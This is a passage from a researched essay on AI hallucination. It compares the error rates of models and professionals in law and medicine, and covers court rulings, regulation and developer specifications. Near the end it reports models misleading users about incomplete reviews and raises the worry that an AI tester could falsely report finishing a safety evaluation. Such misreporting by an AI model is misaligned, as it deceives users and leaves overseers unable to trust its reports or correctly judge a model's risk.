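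Because AI use is growing, even a flat count of fake citations is encouraging. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). If AI-assisted filings still contained fake citations as often as they used to, the count should be rising, unless judges have stopped writing about them.

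But the database can't include errors that nobody noticed, and Charlotin says it doesn't track all fake citations. It is easier to discover that a case doesn't exist than to discover that a real case doesn't support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose AI-revised brief contained invented quotations. When the other side complained, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. In tests by Fan and colleagues, search similarly reduced invented sources much more than invented details.

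Raising standards only for legal products would have missed many of these cases. Courts named a tool in only 117 of the American decisions involving lawyers. About half of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Even legal research tools that look up sources hallucinated 17–33% of the time in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

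### From transcription software to medical records

Whisper is a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In one recording, the speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false information about a person. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, so they were more likely to appear in transcripts of people with aphasia.

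A one percent error rate may be tolerable for video captions, but Whisper is also used in medicine. In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press that more than 30,000 clinicians used a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla deleted the original recordings, so a doctor who doubted a sentence could check it only against her memory. The company said it knew that Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem.

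The 1% figure doesn't carry over to hospitals, since Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and doctors could edit the notes. In a later trial that better reflects practice, Lukac and colleagues (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla's tool, a similar one from Microsoft, or neither. Nabla's users spent about 10% less time writing notes than doctors without a tool. Doctors who used the tools reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. This suggests that doctors catch most serious errors, but a trial of this size could easily miss rare but severe harm.

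### Whether warnings make people check

Errors would do less harm if people checked more carefully when they moved to a more serious use, but experiments have found considerable overreliance, meaning that people accept a system's output more often than its reliability warrants. Even professionals do this. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem they had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

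In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare products using either a chatbot or a traditional search engine. Chatbot users finished faster and were about as accurate as search engine users when the chatbot's information was right, but they tended to accept its mistakes. In a second experiment, the researchers highlighted in color the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. People then spotted far more of the errors and made better decisions.

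The wording of a warning also matters. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people, most of them using a fictional AI search engine, answered medical questions. When the search engine began uncertain answers with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

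Warnings can also make people distrust right answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions from a law school admission test and on estimating quantities in pictures. The researchers tested a general disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left people to work out the final answer themselves. These methods reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the model. Warren and colleagues' confidence labels had little effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. Highlighting may have worked better for product comparisons because it showed people which figure to look up, and doing so was easy.

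General warnings have done little to stop lawyers from filing citations invented by AI. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, notes that the filings continued despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Lawyers can easily check a citation, and they risk their own money and reputation if they file a fake one. Someone who casually asks a chatbot about a medicine has less reason to suspect an error and may not know where to check the answer.

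Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested stronger measures that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as asking them to decide for themselves first. These reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital can require such a step of its staff, but a company with a free chatbot has little reason to require it of everyone. When a casual question turns out to be serious, the user's main protection is therefore a model that is less likely to state something false.

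## How models' errors compare with those of professionals

Mollick's standard is whether an AI does better than the best person who could actually help. Applying it requires error rates for both. Medicine has the most data. The results depend heavily on whom researchers compare the AI with, and on whether it works alone, advises a professional or talks to a patient.

### Diagnosing written cases

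The largest gap comes from a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), worked through the same simulated cases as generalist physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full record and reveals a finding only when asked. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the real one and counts it as right if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

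MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The table combines figures from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and the Korean article *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO right | Physicians right |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases, physicians using reference materials | 83% | 36% |
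| The same cases, physicians without reference materials | 83% | 22% |
| 325 emergency department admissions | 80% | 47% |

These differences are large, and they appear in the emergency cases as well as in medical puzzles. But a simulation leaves out several things that matter in a clinic.

The Gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. If someone orders a test that the patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was unnecessary. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged only eight as potentially problematic, so the simulation follows its rules well. However, it involves no real patients whose health depends on the outcome.

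The cases also include few, if any, healthy people, so the results don't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who doesn't have it. Suppose one clinic patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and a system wrongly suspects it in 1% of the others. It would raise about ten false alarms for each real case.

Finally, the comparison was with generalists, but specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, according to a TechCrunch criticism that Park cites. The best available doctor in a large hospital may therefore do much better than 36%, though a patient in a small town may have only a generalist. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

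Another *Science* study, from April 2026, used real emergency cases and found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside also has to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) points out. The two studies tested different systems and scored them differently, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that simulation inflated the gap in the other study.

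### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

A wrong diagnosis may do little harm if the treatment is the same, so *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined what AI systems recommend doing. The researchers built 100 cases from real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in response. For a simple urinary infection, these might include ordering a urine test, prescribing a standard antibiotic or prescribing an opioid.

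Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is a harmful omission, because a good answer should include it, and recommending an action rated 3 or less is harmful advice. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged it severe.

Twenty language models and four specialized clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. If the same split held for the worst system, it would give severely harmful advice in at most about 5% of cases. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest error rates.

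Most of these severe errors are therefore not confident falsehoods. A model that omits an urgent blood test from its recommendations may have made no false statement, and training it to abstain would not correct the omission. Abstaining can also add to the harm. Wu and colleagues calculated that recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. This is a medical example of the refusal penalty in Lei and colleagues' formula. When a model declines to answer, its response should at least include what the patient should do next.

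*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from bad advice in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for harmful advice (0.09) but scored 1.13 for omissions. Caution isn't the only cause of omissions, because Llama 4 Maverick had by far the highest score for them (2.28) and nearly the highest for harmful advice (0.60). A Claude Opus model did the scoring, and Opus was one of the six, so small differences between the models mean little.

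NOHARM also included a randomized study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Plans that combined all of its recommendations with the doctors' own would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or the model's, so the doctors and the AI were missing different things.

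The scores measure the harm that written answers could cause, not harm to actual patients. The grading was strict. An action that an answer implied but didn't state often counted as an omission, and many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. The cases came from outpatient care and were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to hospital wards. But the same grading applied to physicians and AI systems, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute error rates.

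### A second opinion in working clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool during visits with real patients. Clinical officers provide most of its care. They have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and often have no senior colleague to ask. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The clinician has to read a red alert but can reject its advice.

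Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold until a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would otherwise have sent him home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Of these clinicians' patients, 3.8% later reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers worked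 for Penda, OpenAI and the local government, and Penda and OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial by a more independent team, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

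The trial was too small to rule out either a benefit from the tool or rare but serious harm. Treatment rarely fails in primary care, and one of the researchers told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, roughly 14 times as many as took part.

Experts in the trial reviewed the AI's advice in 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of it as safe and appropriate, 4% as neutral and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of these cases, partly followed it in 57% and rejected it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. A human who can overrule the AI is therefore an imperfect safeguard, and may also lose much of the benefit by not following good advice.

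Both Penda studies compare clinicians who have a second opinion from a model with clinicians who don't, rather than comparing a model's error rate with a clinician's. Their comparison is closer to the choice that a clinic with few doctors faces. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it responded quickly, but it is an old model, and a current one might do better.

### When patients ask a chatbot themselves

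A patient at home has no clinician to check a model's advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

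When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high among people without a chatbot. The models on their own chose the right level of care less often, in 56% of cases. People chose it about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those with and without a chatbot.

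The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important details. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Kelly and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency on much easier questions.

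People also had trouble sorting good suggestions from bad. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were right, and users' final lists contained 1.3, of which 39% were right. If everything on those lists came from the model, users discarded about 44% of its wrong suggestions, but also about 31% of its right ones.

The chatbots failed this test, which compares them with available help more directly than any other here because many people would otherwise search the web. All three models are now old, so current ones may do better, especially if they ask about missing symptoms. But a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show that they do, because Bean and colleagues found that scores on exam questions about the same topics hardly predicted how well people would do with a model's help. When simulated patients replaced the people, the results were better but only weakly matched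 those of real people. MAI-DxO's success with the Gatekeeper is therefore weak evidence of how it would do with a worried person typing on a phone.

### Legal research

In 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared ChatGPT and three specialized legal tools with lawyers. The lawyers, who had research experience and were supplied by a law firm, answered the same questions under the same instructions but could not use generative AI. One question was whether the US Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations. Graders considered whether each answer was substantially correct, supported by citations and easy to understand, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

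The AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 of the 200 questions. On those questions, AI led by an average of 31 percentage points. ChatGPT did almost as well as the specialized tools, with all four products within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). One of the tools, Alexi, was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%, according to its maker's press release on Business Wire. Lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance, as Scott (2025) notes in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*.

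The products tested may not be typical, because the market leaders didn't appear in the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its scores. More basically, an accuracy figure doesn't distinguish an incomplete answer from an invented one. A lawyer who searches by hand may misread or miss a case, but is very unlikely to make one up. So a product can be more accurate than lawyers on this test and still invent cases that get them fined.

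### Why fewer errors can do more harm

The damage depends on how many errors get past everyone who could catch them. If a source makes e errors and others catch a share q of them in time, the number that do harm is

e(1 − q).

A model can have a lower e than a professional and still do more harm if its q is also lower. Its q might be lower partly because it expresses no doubt when it makes errors. When a doctor says she isn't sure about a dose, her colleagues know what to check.

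Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions and gets 50 wrong, and a pharmacist has time to check 200 of them thoroughly. The doctor marks the 200 she is least sure of, which include 40 of her errors. An AI gets only 30 wrong but sounds equally sure of them all, so the pharmacist has to choose 200 at random and can expect to find 6 errors. The table assumes that he catches every error in the prescriptions he checks.

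| Who prescribes | Errors | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor, who marks her doubts | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The AI, equally sure of everything | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| The AI, if it marked its doubts as well as the doctor does | 30 | 24 | 6 |

The AI makes 40% fewer errors than the doctor but harms more than twice as many patients. To harm as few as she does without flagging uncertainty, it would have to cut its errors to about 12. If it flagged uncertainty as well as she does, it would be safer than her even with no more knowledge than it has now, which is a strong argument for working on calibration as well as accuracy.

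These numbers are invented, but most of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test did sound confident. M3 Global Research also describes a 2026 study in which models settled on one diagnosis too early when several were possible. Doctors can be overconfident too, so researchers still need to measure the advantage in the table's first row.

The same formula shows how large a lead has to be. On the Vals test, Alexi got about 20 answers in 100 wrong, and the lawyers got about 29 wrong. If a supervising lawyer catches half of her colleagues' errors, 14 or 15 errors remain. The tool would do more harm only if she caught fewer than about 28% of its errors, which might happen if its answers look polished or she has stopped checking them. Omissions are even harder to catch. For example, a pharmacist can question a prescription but has nothing to question when a doctor or an AI fails to order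 a test.

A model can repeat the same error for many users, which creates a different risk. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each see one patient a year with a particular rare condition. If each clinic's doctor has an independent 1% chance of giving the wrong treatment, about 10 patients are harmed a year, usually between 4 and 16. If all the clinics instead use one model that has a 1% chance of containing a fault that always produces the wrong treatment, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that all 1,000 patients are. A thousand identical failures may be easier to notice than ten scattered ones, but someone still has to trace them to the model.

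NOHARM offers some evidence that errors cluster in this way. When models reviewed each other's advice, teams of models from different companies did better than teams from a single company. Wu and colleagues infer that models from different companies make partly independent errors. A hospital can therefore reduce the risk of shared errors by having one company's model check another's advice, although adding a weak reviewer sometimes made the advice worse.

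### Where AI already meets the standard

The evidence is strongest for AI that checks a clinician's work. In Nairobi, where the alternative was often no second opinion, two studies found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool. AI already meets the standard there for improving decisions, but the data to show whether it makes patients healthier are missing, and only a much larger trial could supply them.

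AI also appears to meet the standard when it advises a generalist on a written case and no specialist is available. Many of the systems in NOHARM outscored generalists, and MAI-DxO did so by a wide margin in Microsoft's simulation. Neither study tested the AI against specialists working on the same cases, so these results don't justify replacing specialists in hospitals that have them.

In 2025, AI was already more accurate on self-contained legal research questions than lawyers working without it. This supports using AI for a first draft, but not filing that draft unchecked. We still need to know how many of the AI's errors, and how many of the lawyers', would mislead a court.

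The standard was not met for people deciding at home whether they need a doctor. Repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with current models would show whether this is still true. Error rates for models alone can't show this. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), for example, cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe answers to 5–13% of 222 patient questions. To judge those rates, we would need to know how often a web search, or a doctor with ten minutes to spare, would have given unsafe answers to the same questions.

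The most important missing data in all of these areas is the share of errors that people catch. Researchers could measure this by planting the same mistakes in two sets of notes, labeling one as a doctor's and the other as an AI's, and counting how many a pharmacist finds in each. They would also need to test the errors that doctors and models actually make, since a model's errors may be more plausible than a doctor's.

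## What standard courts, regulators and developers apply

When nobody catches an error in time, the person it harms may sue. Judges then decide whether a company is liable for its chatbot's false statements, and whether it can protect itself by warning users that the chatbot makes mistakes. Regulators and developers try to answer similar questions in advance. They differ in how much they demand when little is at stake, and in whether they are more lenient because the technology is new.

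### Three court cases

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the chatbot, passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline didn't accept claims after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the full and reduced fares.

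Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He required the company to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading, and he made no allowance for the chatbot's novelty. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The airline also didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, and a company that prepared its case better might have more success.

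OpenAI won a case in Georgia in which the user had far more reason for doubt. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, recounts how a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. ChatGPT's summary falsely stated that someone had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 the judge rejected his claim for three separate reasons:

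- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless.
- He admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

Warnings mattered in deciding what a reader would believe. OpenAI repeatedly tells users that ChatGPT can be wrong. According to AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT had also warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and within 90 minutes he knew this accusation was false. Because he had much more than a general disclaimer, the ruling only weakly supports the idea that such a disclaimer is enough.

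Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it hallucinated. The judge replied that such a rule would make a developer liable "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". She asked instead what a reasonably careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and Walters had no evidence about that. Her test resembles Evans and colleagues' standard for negligent falsehoods, which also compares a system with what others can do. Goldman criticizes the judge's test because OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not.

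A year later, a German court was much stricter. In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a publisher's shop, and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a machine-written summary above the search results, began with "yes". It described the shop as known for dubious practices and linked it to unrelated companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

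In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The judges treated the AI overview as Google's own statement because the AI had composed the wording and none of the linked pages connected the publisher to the other companies. Under German injunction law, the publisher didn't have to show that Google was at fault.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a company is liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with more research, just as a magazine is liable for a misleading headline on its cover. Nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable, either. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link. Google said liability would make AI in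 search impossible, but offered no evidence.

| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The user | The person described | The companies described |
| Did the company have to be at fault? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the company relied on | A link to the correct policy | Repeated warnings, some specific to the request | Links to sources |
| Did that help? | No | Yes | No |
| Result | C$650.88 in damages | Judgment for OpenAI | Order to stop |

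The Munich order doesn't require Google to pay damages. The judges left open whether Google had any duty to check an overview before someone complained, since the publisher had complained in February by email and through Google's form. According to the trade magazine Security Management, Google will appeal. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the company still says "people can dig deeper and verify".

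### How much a warning should count

Four days after the Munich ruling, the Regional Court of Berlin II took a view closer to Google's. It rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The judges thought that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites. The case did not involve defamation, so the two rulings don't directly conflict.

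Grünecker finds the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that publisher-style liability could make companies suppress too much. This is a fair concern, but in the Munich case Google had an option other than suppressing the overview. As LG München I pointed out, it could have compared the overview with its source pages, which would have exposed the invented connection.

The German courts disagreed in part about what ordinary users understand, and the evidence favors the Munich court's view. People in Warren and colleagues' experiment could hardly tell wrong answers from right ones, and the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' study didn't help. Neither study tested search summaries, so a court could still want evidence about those.

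Warnings may also protect companies less as models improve. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that the more people trust AI, the harder it is to argue that a reasonable user wouldn't believe it. *Walters* therefore makes some allowance for the technology while it is immature. Tedone adds that a similar claim might fail in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only person who saw the statement didn't believe it.

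The stakes of a case affect the damages courts award more than the duty of care they apply. Rivers applied an ordinary duty of care to a dispute over a few hundred dollars, then awarded roughly what the error had cost. Damages like these match the penalty for an error to the harm it caused, but few people sue over small losses. Suppose a wrong answer costs each traveler $650, and one in 50 recovers the money. The company then pays an average of $13 per error, so it still has reason to let its chatbot guess more than is good for its customers.

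### Rules on accuracy in Europe and the United States

Regulators can act before an error does harm. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measure they used. The Act sets no minimum percentage. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so developers will have to do better as the technology improves.

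High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients, and the same duties cover AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The law therefore puts high-stakes uses first, but the main difficulty with this approach is that people also ask general systems high-stakes questions. A system's status depends largely on what its provider intends it for, so a general chatbot doesn't normally become high-risk just because a patient asks it about a drug dose.

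An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. A major reason was that the technical standards companies need in order to show compliance weren't ready. The delay was thus more a response to immature standards than to immature AI, though developers benefit either way. The Act also gives little direct help to people defamed by an AI. LG München I noted that it only lets them complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

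The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also covers everyday chatbots. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. The Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as the murderer of his children can invoke this rule, even though nobody would have classed his question as high-risk. The Munich publishers could not, because the GDPR protects only human beings. The law therefore comes close to requiring truthful statements about people in every use of a chatbot, but it doesn't cover errors that don't involve personal data, such as a wrong drug dose in a general answer.

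European data protection law also makes little allowance for immature technology. In 2024, a taskforce of European data protection authorities examined ChatGPT and concluded that warning users about errors is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It added that companies can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. This standard is hard to meet because a model's falsehoods aren't stored in a database where they could be corrected, and the model may generate them anew each time.

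The United States has no comparable general rule on the accuracy of AI, so the Federal Trade Commission uses its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas don't establish that either company broke the law, or that hallucinations are a main concern of the inquiry.

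The legal test for an unfair practice is close to the cost rule. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. For a chatbot, that depends on how much harm its errors do, whether users could have caught them, and how much its right answers are worth. New products aren't exempt, but one that makes many errors could still be fair under this test if it helped people enough. Deception depends more on what a company leads its customers to expect, so a company that advertises expert reliability takes a greater legal risk than one that is open about its product's limits.

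### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking is better than scoring by accuracy alone, but it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it answers. Any penalty for wrong answers produces the same ranking, so a model could follow it and answer whenever it is 10% sure, or only when it is 99% sure.

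Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model asked about law, medicine or money should provide information but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. A good answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, mentions other causes, and describes when to see a doctor. An answer that names a condition as the diagnosis breaks the rule. In a similar example about buying a stock, a reply that offers little beyond a disclaimer also breaks the rule, so OpenAI treats unhelpful caution as a failure too. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override this rule.

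OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should be truthful on all subjects by default and that only an explicit instruction can override this. A user can get invented statistics for a satirical article, because nobody expects those to be true, but a model shouldn't conclude from a casual tone that accuracy doesn't matter. This default suits a general chatbot, which can't tell whether a user is a novelist or a patient. OpenAI combines this minimum standard with extra caution where the stakes are high.

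Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be calibrated, acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. The same standard of honesty applies to small talk and to medicine, so Anthropic is closest to those who want truthfulness everywhere. Stakes matter mainly in its guidance on harm, where Claude has to weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm would be against the downsides of being unhelpful. Anthropic also differs from OpenAI on lying. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec permits a lie as a last resort to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential, while Anthropic wants Claude to decline to reveal such instructions without lying about them.

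OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec for behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that those models don't yet fully comply. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle questions that rest on false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. The standard can therefore become stricter as the technology improves, as Evans and colleagues wanted, but OpenAI both sets it and judges whether its models meet it.

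These documents are weak evidence of what models do. The Model Spec requires a model to be open about its own actions, yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 models nearly always misled the user about incomplete reviews. Developers also respond to customers who dislike hedging. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it promised more accurate answers and fewer unnecessary caveats, and credited user feedback for the changes. Removing a caveat from a correct answer improves it, but removing too many will make wrong answers more convincing.

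### Hallucination in safety frameworks

Leading developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will respond if a model becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for risks from the most advanced capabilities and its Model Spec for behavior in general. The 2025 version of the framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It doesn't track hallucination, but OpenAI tests its models for truthfulness separately. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also concentrates on catastrophic risks.

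This division matches the view that more dangerous faults should be addressed first. It is reasonable for ordinary errors because OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is so high. The 2025 framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The six million wrong answers a day used earlier as an illustration for ChatGPT would cost $200 billion a year only if the average error cost about $90.

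The division is harder to defend when companies use AI to test other AI. Greenblatt's worry about AI that oversells its work applies here, because if an AI falsely reports that it completed a safety evaluation, the developer could wrongly place a new model below the framework's danger threshold. A developer that relies on AI testers should therefore set a limit on false reports in the framework, even if it leaves errors such as invented book titles to its chatbot team.
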